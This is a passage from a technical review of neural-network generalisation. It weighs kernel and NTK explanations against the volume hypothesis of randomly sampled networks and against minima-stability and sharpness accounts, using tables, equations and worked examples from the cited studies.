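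| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying internal signals together | Higher complexity, even with rectified linear units |
| Greater width | No effect |

The difference between units comes partly from how they respond to large weights. Because max(0, ct) = c × max(0, t) for any positive c, multiplying a layer's weights by 100 makes the output of a rectified linear unit 100 times as large without changing its shape, apart from the effect of bias terms. The same scaling does change the shape of a tanh unit's output. The function tanh(x) rises gently around zero, while tanh(100x) jumps from −0.96 to 0.96 between x = −0.02 and x = 0.02. Several layers of such jumps produce a rapidly varying function.

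Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency by making its output a sum of sine waves with adjustable coefficients. With random coefficients, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found the network practically useless because it generalises so poorly. Gradient descent therefore does not produce simple functions in every architecture.

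This result is consistent with the kernel explanation, though. If training adjusts only the coefficients, every wave has the same eigenvalue, so gradient descent learns all frequencies at the same speed and has no spectral bias. The architecture determines both the random functions and the kernel, so changing the units usually changes both.

Teney and colleagues report that a network's complexity before training correlates strongly with its complexity after training. They caution that a network can match the target's complexity and still generalise poorly, since networks with equal complexity scores can produce visibly different patterns. They used only two-dimensional grids, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the outputs of random networks vary between photographs.

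### Tasks for which the usual bias is wrong

If the architecture sets the bias, one can try to choose a better bias for each task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the network's activation function, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with that function, starting from new weights each time, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data.

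On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the learned units were hardly better than rectified linear ones. When the search started from a rectified linear unit, it ended at a smoothed version very similar to one already in wide use. The standard bias therefore seems close to the best available for classifying images.

When the same networks had to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, accuracy fell and the learned units now clearly helped. The improved networks computed more complex functions, measured by how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training images.

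The researchers conclude that predicting numbers requires more complex functions. In a kernel method, however, part of the difficulty comes from intermediate class scores. Kernel regression depends linearly on the labels, so its numerical output is the sum of each digit multiplied by that digit's class score. An image that scores 0.5 as a 1 and 0.5 as a 7 gets the value 4, whereas a classifier would choose 1 or 7. Steeper functions can reduce such errors by avoiding intermediate scores.

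Tables of measurements and categories are a clearer case. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data by a sequence of thresholds, but networks with learned units did about as well as the trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and low complexity was still best for some.

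### Drawing weights until they fit

Most networks with random weights do not fit the training data, so the simplicity of the functions they compute does not show that gradient descent is unnecessary. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) therefore studied only random networks that do fit the data. They found these by "guess and check": they drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly, and otherwise drew again.

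Chiang and colleagues trained a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such a network can fit all its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so good test accuracy was not guaranteed. Yet networks that fit the training images with randomly guessed weights performed about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than those that generalise badly.

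The comparison matched networks by their training loss, after rescaling the weights, because networks that classify all the training images correctly can still differ in their margins. Without this matching, gradient descent did much better, because most guessed networks had a high loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the starting weights, between −1 and 1, were unusually large for this network. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the classifications are right, and gradient descent almost stops. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks per method, each fitted to the same 16 images of zeros and sevens.

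| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Scaling the weights does not affect guess and check, because it does not change which class a network of rectified linear units chooses. So the architecture raised accuracy from 50%, the level of chance, to about 83%, and properly tuned gradient descent removed nearly four fifths of the remaining errors. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check, test accuracy improved in almost every case, even though those networks already fitted the training data.

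Wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with guess and check, and width did not change the chance that a random network fitted the data. This is consistent with the finding that width does not affect the complexity of random functions, and it suggests that the benefit of width comes from training. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check and the same or worse with gradient descent, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

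### Small tasks and larger ones

The main objection to these experiments is that they are small. Assigning two classes by coin flip fits 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Real networks need fewer attempts, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of labels. Zeros and sevens are also easy to tell apart, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the tasks were simple.

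Chiang and colleagues tried larger training sets and more classes with other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. But they acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that keeps changes that reduce the loss moves toward lower loss, as gradient descent does, so it may share some of the same bias.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 training images by estimating the volumes instead of drawing random weights until a network fit the images. Its networks have about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. The method moves between settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It tends to reject moves towards combinations it estimates to be common,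 which pushes it towards rare ones, including settings that fit every training image. Some runs took more than three weeks.

For the smallest network, the table shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images, alongside the test accuracy of full-batch gradient descent. The last column divides the error of random sampling by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
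|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes for larger training sets and often found that typical networks that fit the training data generalised at least as well as trained ones.

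The conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage of gradient descent. Both accuracies rise with more data, which leaves less room for a gap between them. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage shrinks on Fashion-MNIST but grows on MNIST, where all three networks tested show the same increase between 30 and 600 images. Networks with weights of ±1 also need a modified training method, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Still, 75% accuracy on ten classes from 600 images shows that the architecture contributes a great deal even without gradients.

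### The kernel of a random network

A wide network adds up many independent random contributions, so its outputs at any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. Its kernel, written C here, is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs over random draws of the weights. For one hidden layer of rectified linear units without bias terms, and inputs of length one at an angle θ,

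C(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π.

Like the NTK, this kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so its eigenfunctions on an evenly covered circle or sphere are the same waves and harmonics. On the circle, its eigenvalue at an even frequency k is proportional to 1/(k² − 1)². It therefore falls roughly as 1/k⁴, compared with roughly 1/k² for the NTK. Claim 2, that the top eigenfunctions are low-frequency, holds for both kernels here, with the same exception for the missing odd frequencies.

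The probability density of a list of outputs y is proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀC⁻¹y).

For four inputs spaced a quarter turn apart on the circle, C is 0.5 between an input and itself, 0.159 between neighbours and zero between opposite points. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 0.818 and the alternating pattern has eigenvalue 0.182. The outputs (1, 1, 1, 1) are therefore about 5,200 times as likely as (1, −1, 1, −1).

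The exponent has the same form as the complexity measure of Arora and colleagues, with C in place of the NTK. Label power on eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore makes the labels improbable under random weights, as well as slowing training. The rival explanations share much of their mathematics.

In one case, gradient descent produces exactly the same distribution of functions as drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the labels. Suppose the hidden layers stay at their random values and gradient descent trains only the output weights, starting from Gaussian random numbers, until the outputs equal the labels. The gradients are then the hidden activations, so in a wide network the training kernel is C. Gradient descent changes only the combinations of output weights that affect the outputs on the training examples, and leaves the rest at their random starting values.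 Drawing output weights from the same Gaussian, and keeping only those that give exactly the right outputs, would fix the same combinations and leave the rest random. The question of whether the architecture or gradient descent caused the generalisation therefore has no clear answer in this case.

Practical training differs in two ways. First, it adjusts all the layers, which replaces C with the NTK or with a kernel that changes during training. Second, guess and check accepts any network that predicts the right classes, even by a small margin. This may explain much of the gap that Peleg and Hein found, since their trained networks classified the images by larger margins.

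Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling on their seven-input network. They measured how often training found each function that fitted the data, and used the Gaussian process to estimate how often random sampling would. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. However, they used two variants of stochastic gradient descent, because the plain version never reached zero training error.

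Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued more generally in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021) that stochastic gradient descent behaves much like randomly sampling networks that fit the data. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinite width. Both results may hold, because the two methods can give functions similar probabilities over many orders of magnitude and still differ widely in average accuracy. In 2025 work summarised by Pakman and colleagues, Mingard's group found that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. Moving networks towards chaotic behaviour weakened this bias towards simple functions and harmed generalisation.

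### From probability to error bounds and compression

If training does resemble random sampling, the probability of the labels limits the test error. Let P be the probability that a random network gives all n training labels correctly. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem by which the average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)]/(n − 1),

except with probability δ. When P is large, a few random guesses are enough to fit the labels, so the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. For coin-flip labels, P is typically no more than 2⁻ⁿ and the bound is no better than 50%.

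They estimated P with the Gaussian process for 10,000 images, labelled by whether they belonged to the first five classes of the dataset.

| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Bound | Fully connected network: error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the datasets sensibly and rise as more labels are randomised. Working backwards from the bounds for the convolutional network gives a −log₂ P of about 2,050 for the MNIST labels and 9,550 for the CIFAR-10 labels, while coin-flip labels would average at least 10,000. A random network therefore favours the real CIFAR-10 labels only slightly, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the kernels of untrained networks align poorly with these labels.

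The quantity −log₂ P is also a length in bits, the number needed to record the labels with a code that gives short descriptions to probable lists. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build a theory on such lengths. They suppose that a network chooses the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits each label costs because the rule predicts it imperfectly.

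Suppose a rule based on an object's colour takes 10 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on its shape takes 110 bits and wastes 0.1 per label. The shape rule uses fewer bits in total once there are more than 250 examples. A third rule, which also encodes peculiarities of the places where the pictures were taken, might take 1,110 bits and waste 0.05 per label, so it would have the lowest total beyond 20,000 examples. If colour and place are unreliable in new settings, a network that learns the rule with the lowest total is most robust when trained on between 250 and 20,000 examples.

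Marty and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with an added colour and a small watermark, both related to the label. They report that networks switched between relying on these features in the order the theory predicts. The preferred function depends on the amount of data, so a fixed preference for simple functions does not fully describe the result.

The compression theory doesn't explain where the preference comes from. The researchers estimate L(p) by adding up the loss from predicting each label using the earlier ones, so a rule counts as simple if the learner can learn it from few examples. For a kernel method, these are mostly rules with power on the top eigenfunctions. The theory can predict when a network will switch features, but the description lengths it relies on may therefore depend on the kernel.

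### What would separate the two accounts

Giving each layer its own learning rate could help decide between the accounts, because it changes the NTK but not the probability of each function under random weights. Most other changes to a network cannot, because they alter both kernels. The NTK is a sum of one term per layer, and each layer's learning rate scales its term. In the example with four inputs, training only the output layer fits the constant pattern 4.5 times as fast as the alternating one. Training only the hidden layer fits both at the same speed, because the hidden layer's kernel is zero between different inputs. If every network were trained until it fitted a set of photographs, and test accuracy still followed such changes in the kernel, then the probability of each function under random weights could not be the whole explanation.

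A very wide network sampled at random to fit examples of a sparse parity acts as a fixed kernel method, so it recovers as little of the parity as the NTK does. Trained networks of ordinary width do learn sparse parities, so here gradient descent adds something that neither the random functions nor the initial kernel provides.

Random sampling may do better in deep, narrow networks, where the Gaussian process no longer applies. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of matrices must match partial information about an unknown matrix. They proved that random sampling fails to generalise when the width is large relative to the depth, and succeeds when the depth is large relative to the width. Peleg and Hein, using small sets of photographs, found that depth had the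 opposite effect. Nobody has yet sampled ordinary deep networks on training sets large enough to show which result applies to them.

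## Whether large step sizes select smooth functions

According to another rival to the kernel account, gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves steeply in the weights, and the minima where it can settle correspond to smooth functions. Smoothness would then depend on where training can end, whereas in the kernel account it comes from the order in which training fits the labels.

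### Why steep minima are unstable

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as L(w) = ½hw², with a minimum at zero and curvature h. The gradient is hw, so a step with learning rate η gives

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηhwₜ = (1 − ηh)wₜ.

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature h must be below 2/η. At exactly 2/η, the weight keeps jumping between two values. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by −0.9, so the weight overshoots but converges. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the weight moves away from the minimum however close it starts.

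With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. Near a minimum, the distance from the minimum along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors behaves like w in the example. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and gradient descent can stay near a minimum only if the sharpness is at most 2/η.

Practical training often reaches this limit. *The Road Taken* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues (2021) with the term "edge of stability", which describes how sharpness tends to approach 2/η in full-batch training. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), they documented this behavior across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

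Sharpness also has a direct link to the NTK. If a network fits all n labels exactly and the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ) ∇f(w; xᵢ)ᵀ.

The NTK uses the same gradients, so the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix equal the kernel matrix's nonzero eigenvalues divided by n. The stability condition therefore limits the top eigenvalue of the final kernel, but it doesn't involve how the labels align with the eigenvectors.

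### Fewer and gentler bends

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, turned this condition into a statement about the learned function. They studied networks with one input and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at bends. If the network fits every label and no bend falls exactly on a training input, a stable minimum satisfies

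∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The second derivative f″ is zero except at the bends, so the left side adds up the change in slope at each bend, multiplied by a weight g. The weight depends only on the training inputs. To find it at x, take the inputs to the right of x and compute

(their share of the data)² × (their average distance from x) × √(1 + (their average)²),

then do the same for the inputs to the left and keep the smaller result. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. The table gives the largest change in slope that a function with a single bend can have.

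| Learning rate η | Limit, 1/η − 1/2 | Largest slope change at x = 0 | Largest slope change at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 68 | 55,000 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 14 | 12,000 |

Quadrupling the step size cuts the permitted bending nearly fivefold. The limit hardly matters near the edge of the data at either step size, because a unit that bends the function at 0.9 can be active on as few as 5% of the inputs and so adds little to the average curvature of the loss. There is no limit on bending outside the data.

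The proof shows that any weights producing the function f have a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx. The 1 comes from the output bias, since the derivative of the network's output with respect to it is 1 at every input. Stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η, and combining the two bounds and rearranging gives the inequality.

In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues trained two networks identically until they were close to a minimum, then tripled the step size for one of them. Its loss jumped, and it settled at a different minimum, where the network computed a smoother function. Both runs had the same starting weights, so those cannot explain the difference.

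The limit on bending penalises high-frequency waves, because for waves of equal amplitude the average of |f″| grows as the square of the frequency. But a sharp corner counts no more toward the limit than a gentle curve with the same total change in slope and the same weight g, even though the corner contains high frequencies. The result therefore favours functions with few bends, which only loosely matches what claim 2 says about a kernel's top eigenvectors.

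In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) extended the inequality to functions of many input variables by replacing f″ with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along all the input axes. They also trained a network with 200 hidden units on 512 MNIST images of zeros and ones, using different step sizes. Larger steps led to flatter minima, smoother functions and higher accuracy on held-out digits. This is fairly direct evidence for the account, though the task is very easy.

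The permitted functions also depend on the network's depth. Nacson and colleagues describe a pyramid-shaped function of two or more inputs that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate arbitrarily well at any fixed step size. A network with two hidden layers can represent it exactly at a stable minimum.

### From weight sensitivity to input sensitivity

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, give an argument that applies to deep networks too. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, so changing the input has a similar effect to changing those weights. With one input and one first-layer weight, the output is h(wx) for some function h. Its derivative is xh′ with respect to w and wh′ with respect to x, so

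df/dx = (w/x) × df/dw.

A large input magnifies the effect of any change in the weight. If the output is nevertheless insensitive to the weight, it must be even less sensitive to the input. For example, with x = 10 and w = 2, a weight sensitivity of 5 means an input sensitivity of 1. For a full first layer with weight matrix W₁, the relation becomes

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) × ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖.

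At a minimum that fits every label, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average over training examples of the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. A small sum therefore limits how fast the output changes around the training inputs. But full-batch stability only limits the largest eigenvalue, to 2/η, and the sum can be far larger. For a network with a million weights and step size η = 0.1, this bounds the average squared gradient only by 20 million.

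Stochastic gradient descent must meet stricter conditions, because each step uses a different batch and a minimum can be stable on average but not for individual batches. Ma and Ying define stability for higher powers of the distance from the minimum. When stability is defined using the squared distance, the average fourth power of each weight's gradient is at most 4B/η², where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, so smaller batches and larger learning rates tighten the bound.

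In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the two sensitivities were strongly correlated across runs, and both fell with larger learning rates and smaller batches. The bound also depends on the norm of W₁, which could have grown enough to make the bound useless. In the Fashion-MNIST network, this norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps, with almost no increase after step 20,000.

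To get from smoothness to generalisation, they assume that nearly all test inputs lie close to a training input and that the true function also varies slowly. A smooth function that fits the training labels must then be nearly right on those test inputs. This is again the everyday idea that similar inputs have similar labels. The assumption that test inputs lie close to training inputs is doubtful for photographs, unless they lie near a low-dimensional surface.

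### Noisy labels and many dimensions

In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later dropped the requirement that the network fit every label and added to the limit a term that grows with the training loss. They also showed that for n evenly spaced one-dimensional inputs with purely random labels, stable networks cannot fit every label unless the step size shrinks roughly as 1/n².

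If training also reaches a loss at least as low as the true function's, and the true function has limited total bending, the squared error away from the edges of the data falls as n^(−4/5), where n is the number of examples. No kernel method can guarantee a rate better than n^(−3/4) on this class of functions. At these rates, cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples for the stable network and about 22 times as many for a kernel. Kernels do worse because they fit functions with a few sharp corners poorly, while the stability limit allows them.

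Qiao and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 30 noisy samples of a tent-shaped function. Larger step sizes gave functions with fewer bends, while small ones such as η = 0.01 gave functions that followed the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because a very large step can prevent the network from fitting the tent's corner.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for inputs spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the worst-case gap between training and test error for stable networks shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the gap therefore takes at least 45 times as many examples in ten dimensions and about 1,400 times as many in twenty. With weight decay, a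 known bound on the gap halves with 16 times as many examples in any dimension.

The cause is the weight g. In d dimensions, g is roughly proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2) for a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre of a ball of radius 1. At t = 0.5, this factor is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.0002 in ten. Units can therefore keep large weights and stay within the limit by being active on very few examples, which the paper calls "neural shattering".

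The effect appeared when Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With η = 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2/η as expected, but each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The network's squared error relative to the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so it had largely fitted the noise. Training with weight decay and η = 0.01 gave an error of about 0.055. Large steps therefore failed to prevent overfitting, but the comparison doesn't show that they caused it, because it changed both the step size and the regularisation.

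The distribution of the inputs makes a large difference. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that if the inputs lie in a few balls of dimension m, the generalization guarantee depends on m and not on the number of input values. For inputs on a sphere, however, they constructed stable networks that fit every training label.

A hyperplane can separate any point on a sphere from the others, so each of n training inputs on the sphere can have its own hidden unit that is active only on that input. If each unit adds c to the squared gradient at its input, the kernel matrix divided by n has (1 + c)/n on the diagonal and 1/n elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is 1 + c/n. With 1,000 examples and c = 50, the sharpness is 1.05, so the minimum is stable for any step size up to 1.9. Inputs on a line can't each have their own unit,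 because a unit active on a point in the middle is also active on every point to one side of it.

Stability does not exclude such solutions, though training may not find them. Stability alone therefore guarantees very little on an evenly covered sphere, where the kernel's preference for low frequencies is clearest. Real photographs may be harder to isolate in this way than random images. Liang and colleagues suggest that this explains why Zhang and colleagues found real photographs harder to overfit.

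### Sharpness as a predictor of generalisation

A basic objection is that sharpness depends on the weights as well as on the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling the weights of a network with rectified linear units can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's output. For example, a single unit v × max(0, wx) that fits the label 1 at x = 1 has sharpness v² + w². This is 2 when v = w = 1 and about 100 when v = 0.1 and w = 10, although the function is the same.

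So a sharp minimum can generalise well. This objection does not refute the inequality of Mulayoff and colleagues, because the inequality uses the flattest weights that produce each function. In the example, every choice of v and w with vw = 1 has a sharpness of at least 2. A large step size excludes a function only if all the weights that produce it are too sharp.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. These measure how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Earlier studies had found that they correlated well with test error on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation was close to zero or negative, so sharper networks sometimes had lower test error.

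Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to test error, and those settings could help or harm generalisation depending on the task. This agrees with the theory's claim that step size controls sharpness, but weakens the evidence linking sharpness to test error. The sharpness measures used differ from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, so the results do not directly test the 2/η condition.

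Other evidence concerns the noise in stochastic gradient descent. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using the full dataset at every step. With random data augmentation, the network reached 95.67% accuracy, matching a highly tuned stochastic baseline. On a fixed, augmented dataset ten times the original size, full-batch training with gradient clipping and explicit regularisation reached 95.1%, compared with 95.2% for stochastic training. Longer full-batch training without clipping or explicit regularisation reached only 88.4%.

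Gradient noise is therefore unnecessary, at least when something else can replace it. This is evidence against explanations that rely on small batches, including the stricter part of Ma and Ying's theory. It is not evidence against the 2/η condition, which also applies to full-batch training.

### Changing the step size with the kernel fixed

The two accounts predict different effects of step size. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the loss is exactly quadratic in the weights. Its curvature is therefore the same everywhere, so a large step cannot push training towards a flatter minimum. From the same starting weights, every step size that converges eventually gives the same function.

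The kernel account works just as well with very small steps, because halving the step size roughly doubles the number of steps but takes the network through nearly the same functions. The stability limit disappears as η approaches zero, because 1/η grows without bound, so stability cannot explain good generalisation at tiny step sizes. However, a fixed kernel cannot explain why Mulayoff and colleagues' network reached a different function when they tripled the step size.

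Step size can still matter with a fixed kernel if training stops early. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (Beugnot et al., 2022) showed that the learning rate then affects how well the solution fits the target along each eigenvector of the Hessian. This follows from the decay formula. The table gives the error left after 20 steps along two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1.

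| Learning rate | Error left, eigenvalue 1 | Error left, eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 82% |
| 1.9 | 12% | 1.5% |

Each large step overshoots along the top eigenvector, multiplying the error there by −0.9 and the error along the other eigenvector by 0.81. The error along the top eigenvector therefore shrinks more slowly, which reverses the usual order of learning. This happens whenever the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sum of the two eigenvalues, a threshold of about 1.8 here.

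If the top eigenvector is the smoother one, a large step with early stopping fits the less smooth pattern better. This is the opposite of what the stability account predicts for networks. Beugnot and Mairal still found that large learning rates can improve generalisation, including in classification tasks with no mismatch between the training and test data. So better accuracy at large step sizes does not by itself show that training has found a flatter minimum or a smoother function.

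When larger steps make a fully trained network smoother, the kernel must have changed. Jiang and colleagues found that the step size affects how well the final kernel aligns with the labels. But Vyas and colleagues found that changing the learning rate did not remove the advantage of trained networks over fixed kernels, so large steps are probably not the main source of that advantage. A more direct test would be to train a network and its linearised version to the same low loss over a range of step sizes, and measure how fast their outputs vary between held-out images.
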